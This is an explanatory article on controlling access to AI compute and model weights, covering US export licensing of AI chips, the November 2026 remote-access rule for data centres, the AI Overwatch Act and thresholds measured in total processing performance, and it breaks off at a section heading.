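# Controlling and Monitoring Access to AI Compute and Model Transfers

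## What is controlled, and four ways of controlling it

Controls on AI compute and model transfers are the laws, contracts and technical devices that determine who may use large amounts of computing power ("compute") for artificial intelligence (AI), and who may receive a trained AI model. Some are already in use. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and changed its rules again on 19 November 2026, and the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. Many others have only been proposed, and several of those need hardware that nobody has built.

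### Chips, data centres, training runs and weights

An AI chip is a processor built to do the enormous number of multiplications and additions that make up most of AI's arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 and H200 are well-known examples. They are still called GPUs because they descend from graphics processors, which researchers began using to train AI systems around 2010 to 2012.

To make a leading model, developers link thousands of chips with fast networking so that they work as a single machine. They house the chips in a data centre, an industrial building with the necessary power supply and cooling. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Most developers don't own such facilities and rent computing capacity from Amazon,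 Microsoft or Google. Export lawyers call this remote access. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes it as using the chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity, without receiving the hardware.

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. In a training run, chips process a large amount of data, repeatedly measuring how far the model's output is from the right answer and adjusting the weights slightly. The resulting weights are what the developer paid for. Anyone with a copy can run the model, and running it (inference) takes far less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) puts the requirement at 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train a frontier model and a few to run one copy. Inference still uses most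 of the world's AI compute because so many people run so many copies.

Regulators measure compute in two units, one for the size of a training run and one for the speed of a chip. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and the size of a run is the number of FLOP used in training. The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. For chips, US export rules use total processing performance (TPP). The formula is in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls.

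TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The 2 counts each step as two operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip reaches a TPP of 4,800, one of the thresholds for the most tightly controlled class in that text, with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by the bit length makes these rates comparable, and if a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s or H200s, so each chip has a TPP of roughly 16,000, more than three times that threshold.

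### Why chips are easier to control than models

A government worried about AI models might control chips because, in the standard argument from Sastry and colleagues, compute has four properties that the other ingredients of AI mostly lack.

Large concentrations of compute are detectable, because a building that draws as much electricity as a town is hard to hide. Compute is also excludable, because whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by cutting the power, and two customers cannot use the same capacity at once. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good way to count research talent. Finally, its supply chain is concentrated in a few companies. When the paper came out in early 2024, the Taiwanese firm TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using extreme-ultraviolet machines that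 only the Dutch firm ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market in data-centre GPU design. In August 2026, Barnett still described the chain as extremely concentrated.

The controls also need to cover only a small share of chips. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute where some of the paper's authors work, estimates that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips made in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. So a rule can cover nearly all the hardware that matters for large training runs without applying to phones or games consoles.

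Detectability needs more qualification than compute's other properties. Satellite images can show where a data centre is but not what its computers are doing, and most large data centres hold general-purpose computers. Finding out whether a data centre is being used to train a model requires information from its operator.

Unlike chips, which a government can seize, model weights cannot be recalled once someone the government does not know about has a copy. Barnett puts the size of the leading openly published models at about one terabyte, which takes a little more than two hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection, and the sender keeps the original. Ordinary training also leaves many copies, because developers spread the weights over many chips and save checkpoints as they go. No existing technique would let a developer prove to a suspicious government that it had deleted every copy.

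Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs to AI training and the resulting model on four properties. Compute scores high on all four. A trained model scores low on detectability and quantifiability, medium on excludability, and high only on concentration, because few organisations can make one at the frontier. If these ratings are right, a control on models is most likely to work at the developer, before the first copy leaves.

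The argument is strongest for training very large models, and it weakens as training requires less compute. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, the same capability would need between 1/9 and 1/3,600 of the original compute. A compute threshold would need updating at the slower rate and would be meaningless at the faster one. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that some techniques raise a model's capability without extra training compute, by using more computation when somebody runs the model. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers training across scattered hardware, where a regulator who finds one site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger run.

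### Licensing, routing, scheduling and escort

There are many proposals for using these properties, and most fall into four categories based on what they demand of the person who wants the compute or the model. No statute sets out these categories as a scheme, and real rules often mix them.

Licensing means requiring an authority's permission before a sale, use or transfer. An exporter applying to BIS for a licence to ship controlled AI chips must attach a purchase order and state the total TPP, according to the August 2026 text of the regulations on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces US customs and export rules. BIS then generally limits the licence to the quantity on the order.

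Routing means requiring chips, workloads or models to pass through approved places or operators. A US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 requires certain chips bound for China to go through independent testing in the United States first. An earlier and more ambitious version was the "AI Diffusion" rule of January 2025, which BIS formally rescinded in November 2026. As Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains, the rule offered some data-centre operators a single authorisation to build around the world if they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries.

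Under scheduling, a central body decides who may use how much compute, and when. A licensing office can judge each application on its merits and approve them all, but a scheduler has a fixed total to share out, so granting compute to one applicant means refusing or delaying another. Public research computers are the closest familiar example, though the proposals for AI go much further.

Escort-style control means that an authorised person or organisation stays with the machine, the user or the shipment and can intervene. This excludes an inspector who visits twice a year and an observer who may only write reports. Barnett suggests resident inspectors at AI developers, modelled on those of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, as a source of information. They would count as escorts only if they had the power to stop a run.

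### One request under each control

A hypothetical company wants to train a model on 10,000 H100-class chips for 90 days, then send the trained model to a partner abroad.

On the figures above, the request comes to about 160 million TPP, nearly 13 megawatts before cooling, and 21.6 million chip-hours. Using 16-bit numbers, the chips could perform at most about 7.8 × 10^25 operations in that time. Real training runs fall short of peak performance, but this one would cross the EU's threshold at only 13 per cent of peak. It could not reach 10^26, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. If the company trains on 8-bit numbers instead, the maximum doubles and the run could reach 10^26 on the same chips in the same 90 days. A threshold in FLOP therefore depends on the choice of number format, which TPP corrects for.

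| | Getting the chips | The 90 days of training | Sending the model abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Who is the company, who owns it, and what does it want the chips for? The authority grants, refuses or sets conditions. | Is the run within the size and purpose on the permit? A larger one needs a new permit. | Who is the partner, and what can the model do? No file moves before the authority answers. |
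| Routing | Is the supplier an approved data-centre operator? | Has all the work stayed on that operator's machines? | Can the partner use the model through an approved host, without holding the weights? |
| Scheduling | Are 10,000 chips free, and who else wants them? | Has the company kept to its share, and did it stop on day 90? | How much compute may the partner have to run the model? |
| Escort-style control | Is a supervisor in place before the machines start? | Does the supervisor see any reason to halt the run? | Who accompanies the copy, and who stays with it at the other end? |

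The controls are weakest in the last column. A scheduler does almost nothing to control copying, because copying uses next to no compute. A licence works if the company intends to obey it, and otherwise depends on the security around the weights. An escort who was needed at the data centre for 90 days would be needed indefinitely at every place where a copy exists. Routing works best here, since the partner can use the model over a network without ever possessing it.

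A government can also settle the matter earlier by attaching a condition about the model to the chips. The US rule of November 2026 partly does this. It requires a licence for hardware that will give companies tied to China or other arms-embargoed countries remote access to more than 12 million TPP. The law firm Jones Day, in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), notes that the rule also covers remote access used to train models for those companies. If the invented partner were Chinese, the company would be asking for about 13 times the threshold, and the question about the partner would come up before training began.

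### Observing and refusing

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish controls that only observe activity from those that can block it.

The cloud provider's billing records would show the invented company's 21.6 million chip-hours, and the electricity meter would show its 13 megawatts, but neither would stop the company. The provider could stop it by suspending its account, and an authority could do so by withholding a licence. Multiparty sign-off would prevent a run from starting until several parties had each approved it with a cryptographic key, though Ansari considers that idea speculative and knows of no prototype.

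You often can't tell from a control's label whether it observes activity or refuses access. Ansari classifies know-your-customer checks as monitoring, because a supplier uses them to establish who its customer is and what the customer wants. But they become a way to refuse access when the law requires the supplier to turn away anyone who fails. The same taxonomy lists the EU's 10^25 threshold under licensing, although crossing it triggers duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Most of the controls that Ansari considers ready for use today either observe activity or refuse access administratively, through an export office or a cloud provider's account desk. Refusal built into the chip still needs years of development.

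Observation is cheaper and does less harm when it is mistaken, since an honest company does not lose 90 days to a false alarm. But it detects misuse late. The delay is often tolerable with chips, because the operator can cut off a customer in the middle of a run, but observation may be useless with weights, because the file is gone by the time anyone reads the log.

### Where control should sit

Proposals differ on where the power to refuse access should sit. Some would put it at the point of sale, where there are few sellers and a customs border. Others prefer the data centre, whose operator already knows who is renting and can cut them off. Engineers have proposed building the control into the chip, so that it stays with the chip even if the chip is smuggled. There is also a case for an on-site supervisor, for those who trust neither paperwork nor chips. Barnett argues for keeping open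 the option of an internationally agreed central limit on large training runs, because preventing a dangerous model is far easier than containing one. Others would guard the model itself, since the weights are what a thief or a foreign partner ends up with. Some oppose giving anyone this power, and Sastry and colleagues record their objections that licensing shuts out new competitors, concentrates power, and invites the largest firms to capture the regulator.

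## Licensing the sale and shipment of AI chips

Supporters of controlling AI chips at the point of sale argue that few companies sell them, so a government with authority over those companies can control most of the supply before the chips are in use. Chips are also physical goods, so officials can stop a shipment by refusing to license it.

The US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list controlled items, require licences for them and change the rules without consulting the public first. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made some AI chip sales to China possible again, took effect the day it was published.

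Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls can also cover a chip made in Taiwan, because its production depends on US technology. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) notes that BIS kept the rule's worldwide scope for AI chips when it rewrote much of the surrounding regime in November 2026. The duty to apply for a license falls on the chipmaker, which has the most to lose, since a large chipmaker cannot risk its right to export over one order.

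### An application, step by step

Suppose a cloud company in Shenzhen orders 10,000 H200s from Nvidia.

Nvidia first has to classify the product by finding the entry that describes it on the US control list. The classification depends mostly on performance. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) puts it in entry 3A090.a, the most tightly controlled class. A server full of H200s falls under a related entry, 4A090.

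A chip designer might describe a powerful chip as a weak one, so the rules also bind the manufacturer. If BIS has not approved or authorised the designer, the manufacturer must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a. The November 2026 rule left fewer ways to rebut that presumption. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers from several countries, notably Israel, can no longer count as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

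Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and before November, exporting these chips to about 40 countries required a licence, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Those countries included China, which is in Country Group D:5, but not Germany, so a German university could ordinarily buy the same chips without a licence.

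The exporter then checks who the buyer is and who owns it. The licence requirement also covers Chinese companies' operations abroad, so a sale to the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Shenzhen parent needs a licence even though a sale to Germany otherwise would not. The exporter must also check whether the chips are for military use and whether any party to the sale is on the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign parties that face special restrictions.

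The regulations tell BIS how to review each licence application. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the application unless the applicant can justify an approval. Under case-by-case review, BIS and the other reviewing agencies weigh the application without that presumption. Since January 2026, H200s shipped from the United States to users located in China or Macau have qualified for case-by-case review. H200s shipped to the Frankfurt subsidiary, or to China from a warehouse in a third country, still face a presumption of denial.

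If BIS approves the order, it can attach conditions to the licence. For the Shenzhen company, these are the nine certifications and undertakings listed in the January rule. BIS still kept its standard estimate that an application takes 29.7 minutes to submit, which seems too low for this one.

### From the 2022 controls to the Diffusion Rule

BIS announced the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022, with the stated aim of restricting exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. It described its approach as calibrated, meaning it would focus on a few cutting-edge technologies and avoid undue interference with trade. It revised the controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

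The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was much broader. It would have required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide, then relaxed that requirement by tier. Close allies would have been largely exempt, most other countries would have had quotas on the computing power they could import, and arms-embargoed countries would have stayed shut out. Data-centre operators could have obtained a single authorisation instead of a licence for each shipment. Exporters would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

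On 13 May 2025, two days before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text, including a worldwide licence requirement, in the regulations for another 18 months. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS said that in practice it enforced the requirement only for countries in certain groups, chiefly those it lists for national-security, missile or arms-embargo reasons, and for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster describe a lack of clarity throughout this period about which parts of the rule still applied. BIS formally rescinded the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026.

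The episode is evidence both for and against licensing. An agency can impose controls overnight, but it can also drop them just as quickly, and an exporter who read only the regulations would have misunderstood the law for a year and a half.

### The H200 rule of January 2026

In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. The rule that followed covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, often determines how fast the chip can run a model. AMD's MI325X also falls under both limits.

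Several of the conditions protect American buyers. The exporter must certify that selling to China will not delay any existing or new US order for its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must also certify that the sale will not divert factory capacity anywhere in the world from similarly or more advanced chips meant for US users.

BIS's introduction to the rule says that China and Macau may receive no more than 50 per cent of the volume of a product shipped to US customers. The binding text measures this cap in aggregate TPP. For a single product, the two measures are equivalent because every unit has the same TPP. The Shenzhen order of 10,000 H200s fits under the cap only if US customers have already received at least 20,000, and earlier exports to China count towards the same cap.

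The US total runs from the product's commercial launch to the date of the application, so the ceiling rises as American sales grow. An exporter at the ceiling would have sent China one of every three chips it had shipped to the two markets. This limit is loose if the aim is to keep China short of computing power, but it does more to stop China from outbuying the United States in any one product.

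Other conditions concern the buyer's conduct after delivery. The Shenzhen company must describe its physical security and its know-your-customer checks. Nvidia must list any intended remote users who are in, or belong to companies from, China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out the chips, Nvidia must verify that the buyer will not pass on model weights trained on them to any user not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees.

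Every shipment must also go through an independent laboratory before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered and do the testing in the country, and have no financial stake in the sale beyond its fee. It picks a representative sample from each batch and checks that the chips' speed, memory and connections are no better than stated in the application. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason.

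To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip made in Taiwan and bound for Shenzhen has to enter the United States, pass its test and leave again as an American export, even though a direct flight would take only a couple of hours. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* reports that the White House introduced, alongside the new rules, a mechanism to take 25 per cent from exporters. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but bringing the chips into the country first lets the government charge this as a tariff on imports.

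### What China actually received

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports on licensing records that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released on 19 November. They show that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. If the 50 per cent cap applied to all of these approvals, American customers must have received about 1.76 million of the same products.

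None of the approved chips had shipped by May. Maggie Eastland reported in Business Standard in early December 2026 that Nvidia had since stopped selling H200s to China. She also reported that the company still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, and that it had told investors to expect no revenue from China.

The licensing system had approved those 880,000 chips, so it did not keep them out of China. Part of the explanation is China's own import policy. A Lawfare analysis of the AI Overwatch Act describes China as having both approved and throttled imports of the H200. The approvals show how much depends on BIS's review policy. An application for the same chip and buyer that would have faced a presumption of denial in December could succeed a few weeks later.

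### Destination licences in November 2026

The November rule replaced the worldwide licence requirement, which BIS had never enforced, with one that covers fewer countries and that BIS says it will enforce. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries that already needed a licence, because BIS considers the risk that chips sent there will be diverted to places such as China unacceptable. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned that it would consider import restrictions and a lower export control status for countries whose governments tolerate evasion.

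Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in all five countries if the exporter meets reporting requirements. So if an American cloud provider and a Malaysian one build identical data centres in Johor, only the Malaysian one needs a licence for its chips. The exemption makes sense if a US parent company is easier to investigate and punish. It also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage in some of the countries where BIS most fears diversion.

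Law firms disagree about whether the rule added a sixth country, the United Arab Emirates. Holland & Knight lists it as a new licensed destination with an exception for preapproved entities. Morrison Foerster names only the other five countries, as do A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and BIS's own summary of the rule.

The UAE was already under a licence requirement, so the disagreement matters less than it seems. In July 2026 BIS moved the country into a more favoured group for most goods but said it would continue to enforce the requirement for advanced AI chips. It exempted UAE government agencies, two UAE-based AI companies, and certain US-headquartered AI companies and their subsidiaries. The two UAE companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status.

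The July rule had a drafting problem. The law firm Akin Gump noted in *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* that the rule's amendments wrote the exception into the regulations only for the less powerful class of chips, 3A090.b. For the more powerful class, the licence requirement still rested on the worldwide provision left over from the Diffusion Rule. Once BIS deleted that provision in November, it would have needed to name the UAE separately to keep the requirement, which probably explains the entry that Holland & Knight describe. An exporter with a buyer in Abu Dhabi should therefore assume it needs a licence unless everyone receiving the chips is on the approved list.

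### Congress and the AI Overwatch Act

Under all these rules, the executive branch decides who gets a licence, but the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a chance to intervene. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, the House bill would require the administration to notify Congress before approving exports of advanced AI chips to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or the Maduro regime in Venezuela. Congress would then have 30 days to review the licence and could block it with a joint resolution of disapproval. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, compares this with the procedure Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. The Commerce Department would also have to certify that the exports would not leave US customers short of chips.

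Congress would find it hard to block a licence, because a joint resolution needs the president's signature, and a president whose administration wants to grant the licence would probably veto it. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses. The advance notice might matter more than the power to block. The approvals for 880,000 chips became public when a committee chairman released the records, six months after the latest approval. With 30 days' warning, members could have objected while the sales were still pending.

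The Senate version goes further and, according to FDD Action, would write into law President Trump's ban on selling Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, to foreign adversaries. Reports conflict on how long the ban would last in the final text. Eastland puts it at 18 months or more, while Lau and colleagues describe the revised bill as a permanent ban that also covers remote access. Negotiators had not released the text when either report appeared.

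Congress is considering the bill as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) records that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October 2026. In November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that the Senate version included the AI Overwatch Act and two companion bills, one on tracking chips and one on chipmaking equipment. According to Eastland's unnamed sources, on 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, became the only lawmaker whose approval the three bills still needed to be included in the final package.

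That was not yet law, because both houses still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the package was likely to become law, but an earlier chip measure, the Gain AI Act, was dropped from the previous year's bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

### After the chips leave

BIS decides whether to license a sale based on the facts available at the time. The chips then work for years, and BIS can directly observe little of what happens to them.

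Renting was the clearest example of the gap. For four years after October 2022, a Chinese company that could not import a restricted chip could often rent time on the same chip in a Malaysian or Singaporean data centre. BIS controlled where the chips went, and these chips did go to the destinations stated in their paperwork. The November rule is meant to close this route by requiring a licence for data centres that serve Chinese customers.

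Diversion is harder, because the paperwork may be false. Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. Before November 2026, a shipment to a Singapore company with no Chinese parent ordinarily needed no licence, so BIS might have had no application to examine. Lau and colleagues recount that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. BIS put the company on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. The new destination licence for Singapore would bring such a buyer to BIS's attention earlier, but only at purchase.

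The January rule tries to extend the licence's control beyond the export itself by requiring certifications about remote users and model weights. BIS says it will routinely confirm these certifications by whatever methods it deems appropriate. But the only independent check the rule requires is the laboratory test, which is done before export and establishes what the chip is. Whether the Shenzhen company later rents its H200s to a military institute depends on the company's own screening, and on BIS finding out if that screening fails. The Chip Security Act, one of the companion bills, would address this by requiring a way to track exported chips or monitor inventories.

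BIS still has some leverage over buyers who want more chips, because hardware ages and a company that expects to order again has a reason to keep its promises. The November rule uses this leverage by requiring data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies to obtain a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for an operator that plans to expand, but much weaker against a front company set up for one purchase. Even a buyer that BIS cuts off can keep using the chips it has already received.

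## Controlling computing power rented from data centres

The case for controlling AI through cloud providers rests on their continuing relationship with customers. A chip seller usually knows little about what happens to a chip after the sale, but a cloud provider keeps the chip and sells time on it, so it deals with the customer for as long as the customer needs the computing power.

Infrastructure-as-a-service is the industry's name for renting out computing power. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a response to a BIS consultation, Heim and Egan (2023) argued that a government can keep a country from buying or renting chips, but only a provider can keep checking who the user is, measure how much computing power they use, and cut it off at any moment.

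They were also worried that advanced chips could accumulate in China. A few would matter little on their own, but importers can pool them into a larger system, including a military one. A customer can't hoard rented chips, because its access ends with the contract.

The customer keeps whatever it made with the rented computing power, so the power to stop service is useful only if the provider notices the problem before the customer downloads the finished weights.

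Heim and Egan recommended identity checks on customers renting computing power above a high threshold, and refusing that much computing power to companies on the Entity List. They did not want a general ban on renting to China, which would cost American providers business, send customers to less regulated countries and give China more reason to develop its own technology. They thought the government could wait, because it could restrict cloud access quickly once models became dangerous enough. Waiting is reasonable if officials recognise the danger before a customer finishes training a dangerous model.

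### What a provider can see

A provider can tell from its billing records how many chips a customer is renting, of what type and for how long, and can then calculate the largest training run the customer could have done. It doesn't need to open any of the customer's files to do this. A steady load on thousands of linked chips for several weeks suggests training, while a load that rises and falls with the time of day suggests a model answering users.

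A weather model and a language model can take the same number of chip-hours. Usage records don't show what data the customer is training on, what the model is for, or who will receive it. The cloud provider can ask, but it would have to inspect the work to check the answers, and many customers would object to that. The provider also can't see what the customer is renting from other providers.

### Customer checks before November 2026

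For years BIS held that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power. WilmerHale quotes earlier advice in which BIS reasoned that a provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, relied instead on emergency economic powers. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to identify and report foreign customers who used their services to train large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations. Foreign companies reselling American cloud services would also have had to identify their customers. A separate part of the order required developers in the United States to report on their own large models. Commerce proposed the customer rules in January 2024 but had not finalized them when President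 Trump revoked the order a year later.

BIS meanwhile approached the problem by controlling chip exports. Its October 2023 rule required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going. The rule did not specify whether a data centre in Malaysia that bought chips to rent to a Chinese company was buying them "for" that company, and many in the industry assumed it was not. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, according to an article in the National Law Review (2026). When BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it issued guidance advising exporters to scrutinise data centres above 10 megawatts more closely.

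BIS now says the 2023 rule covered renting all along. On this reading, an exporter needed a licence if a Chinese company would be the data centre's main remote user, with more than 50 per cent of its total computing power. Holland & Knight report that BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to disclose the violation voluntarily. Companies that relied on the narrower reading will find this hard to accept, particularly since BIS had told cloud companies that computing capacity was not covered.

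### The November 2026 rule, step by step

The new control, section 744.24 of the export regulations, took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an end-use control, so whether a licence is needed depends on how the chips will be used, not where they are going.

Suppose a data-centre operator in Norway orders 2,000 H100s from a server maker and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Shenzhen. Exporting the chips to Norway does not require a destination licence. The server maker still needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group includes China, Russia, Iran and about 20 other countries, and A&O Shearman note that Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose. The Shenzhen company's share is about 15.8 million TPP, so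 the order needs a licence. BIS will review the application case by case.

The server maker can't avoid the requirement by not asking, because "knowledge" in the export regulations includes being aware that something is highly probable. The maker must also obtain information about the operator's own know-your-customer checks, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers. Exporters have often been able to say that they had no reason to suspect a buyer, but if the operator refuses to provide enough information, or can't, BIS presumes that the maker knows about a prohibited use unless the maker resolves the matter before shipping.

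The rule also adds together the computing power at "linked data centres", which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes as sites whose physical or digital connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. If the Norwegian operator puts 500 of the Shenzhen company's chips in Sweden and runs both sites as one pool, all 1,000 chips still count together.

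The words "to or for" extend the control to indirect customers. According to BIS's introduction to the rule, a data centre is covered when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to such a company. The last case is very broad. A French developer that rents 1,000 H100s in Norway and supplies a model to a Chinese bank might fall under it, though it isn't clear how much of the chips' capacity would count as being for the bank.

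The operator may also need a licence itself. If it starts with only Norwegian universities as customers and signs the Shenzhen company a year later, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, even though the chips have not moved. The operator must get a licence for that transfer even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in importing them. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that anyone who ships covered chips without a licence must now warn the recipient of this requirement and keep a record of the warning.

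Data centres that already serve restricted companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, when the 90-day period ends. A pending application is not enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the rule does not define the "significant volume" of computing power that brings a data centre under this deadline, but WilmerHale thinks BIS probably meant the 12 million threshold.

The one exception is for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. The customer must use the rented computing power for nothing else, and the system must not generate new text, images, video or software, or contain a model that does. A shop whose recommender also writes product descriptions would not qualify. Anyone relying on the exception must report to BIS the customer's name, the aggregate TPP and the checks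 they made. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) found that the exception is inconsistent with BIS's introduction, according to which operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence. That would leave the exception with little purpose. A Chinese retailer renting servers in Singapore needs BIS to settle this before February.

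Section 744.24 gives American companies no special treatment. An American provider that brings chips into its Malaysian data centre under the exemption from the destination licence still needs a licence to rent them to the Shenzhen company. Location matters more than nationality because the rule regulates exports and transfers abroad. Chips in a Virginia data centre have not left the country, so the National Law Review article concludes that the rule's text does not cover them. The Shenzhen company could therefore rent the same 1,000 H100s there without triggering this control. The customer checks in the 2023 order, which applied to American providers, would have helped fill that gap if the training run was large enough.

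### What 12 million TPP can do

The regulations define aggregate TPP as the total TPP of all covered chips or equipment in a group. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. The National Law Review estimates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, or five of its 72-chip GB200 racks, would also exceed it.

Suppose a customer runs 758 H100s for a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed, using 16-bit numbers. Dividing TPP by the bit length gives trillions of operations per second, so:

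758 × 15,832 ≈ 12 million TPP

12 million ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17

7.5 × 10^17 × 31.5 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

That is less than a tenth of 10^26, the threshold in the 2023 order, and slightly below the EU's 10^25. Reaching 10^26 on these chips would take about ten and a half years, or about half that with 8-bit numbers at the same 40 per cent utilisation. To reach 10^26 in one year with 16-bit numbers, the customer would need about 8,000 H100s, or 127 million TPP.

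The threshold is low if BIS only wants to prevent the largest training runs. WilmerHale calls it notably low, and the Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import more than twice as much each year without a licence. But BIS says it also wants to restrict the running of advanced models, and 758 H100s could run dozens of copies of a model that needs only a few chips. A low threshold also makes it harder to assemble a large training run from many small contracts.

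A low threshold will be harder to enforce than a high one. At the power consumption given earlier for a cluster of H100s, 758 chips draw a little under one megawatt before cooling. That is about a tenth of the level at which BIS's 2025 guidance called for closer scrutiny, and one customer of that size could easily go unnoticed among the others in a large data centre. Satellite images won't show it, so BIS would have to learn about it from the operator, the supplier or an informant.

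TPP measures speed, so the threshold also doesn't depend on how long a customer rents the chips. As the rule is written, a company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend is over the limit and one that rents 700 for five years is under it, although the five-year customer gets several hundred times as much computation. A limit on speed is simpler to apply because a supplier can calculate the total speed from the customer's order before anyone uses the chips. The 2023 order's limit matched the size of a training run better, but a provider could only be sure that a customer had reached it by adding up months of use.

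The older 50 per cent test covers some rentals that fall below the new threshold. If the Shenzhen company rents 60 of the 100 H100s in a small data centre, it has less than 1 million TPP, but it is the main user, so on BIS's reading the chips needed a licence when the data centre bought them. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the company could exceed the new threshold by renting less than 1 per cent of the capacity.

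### Split accounts

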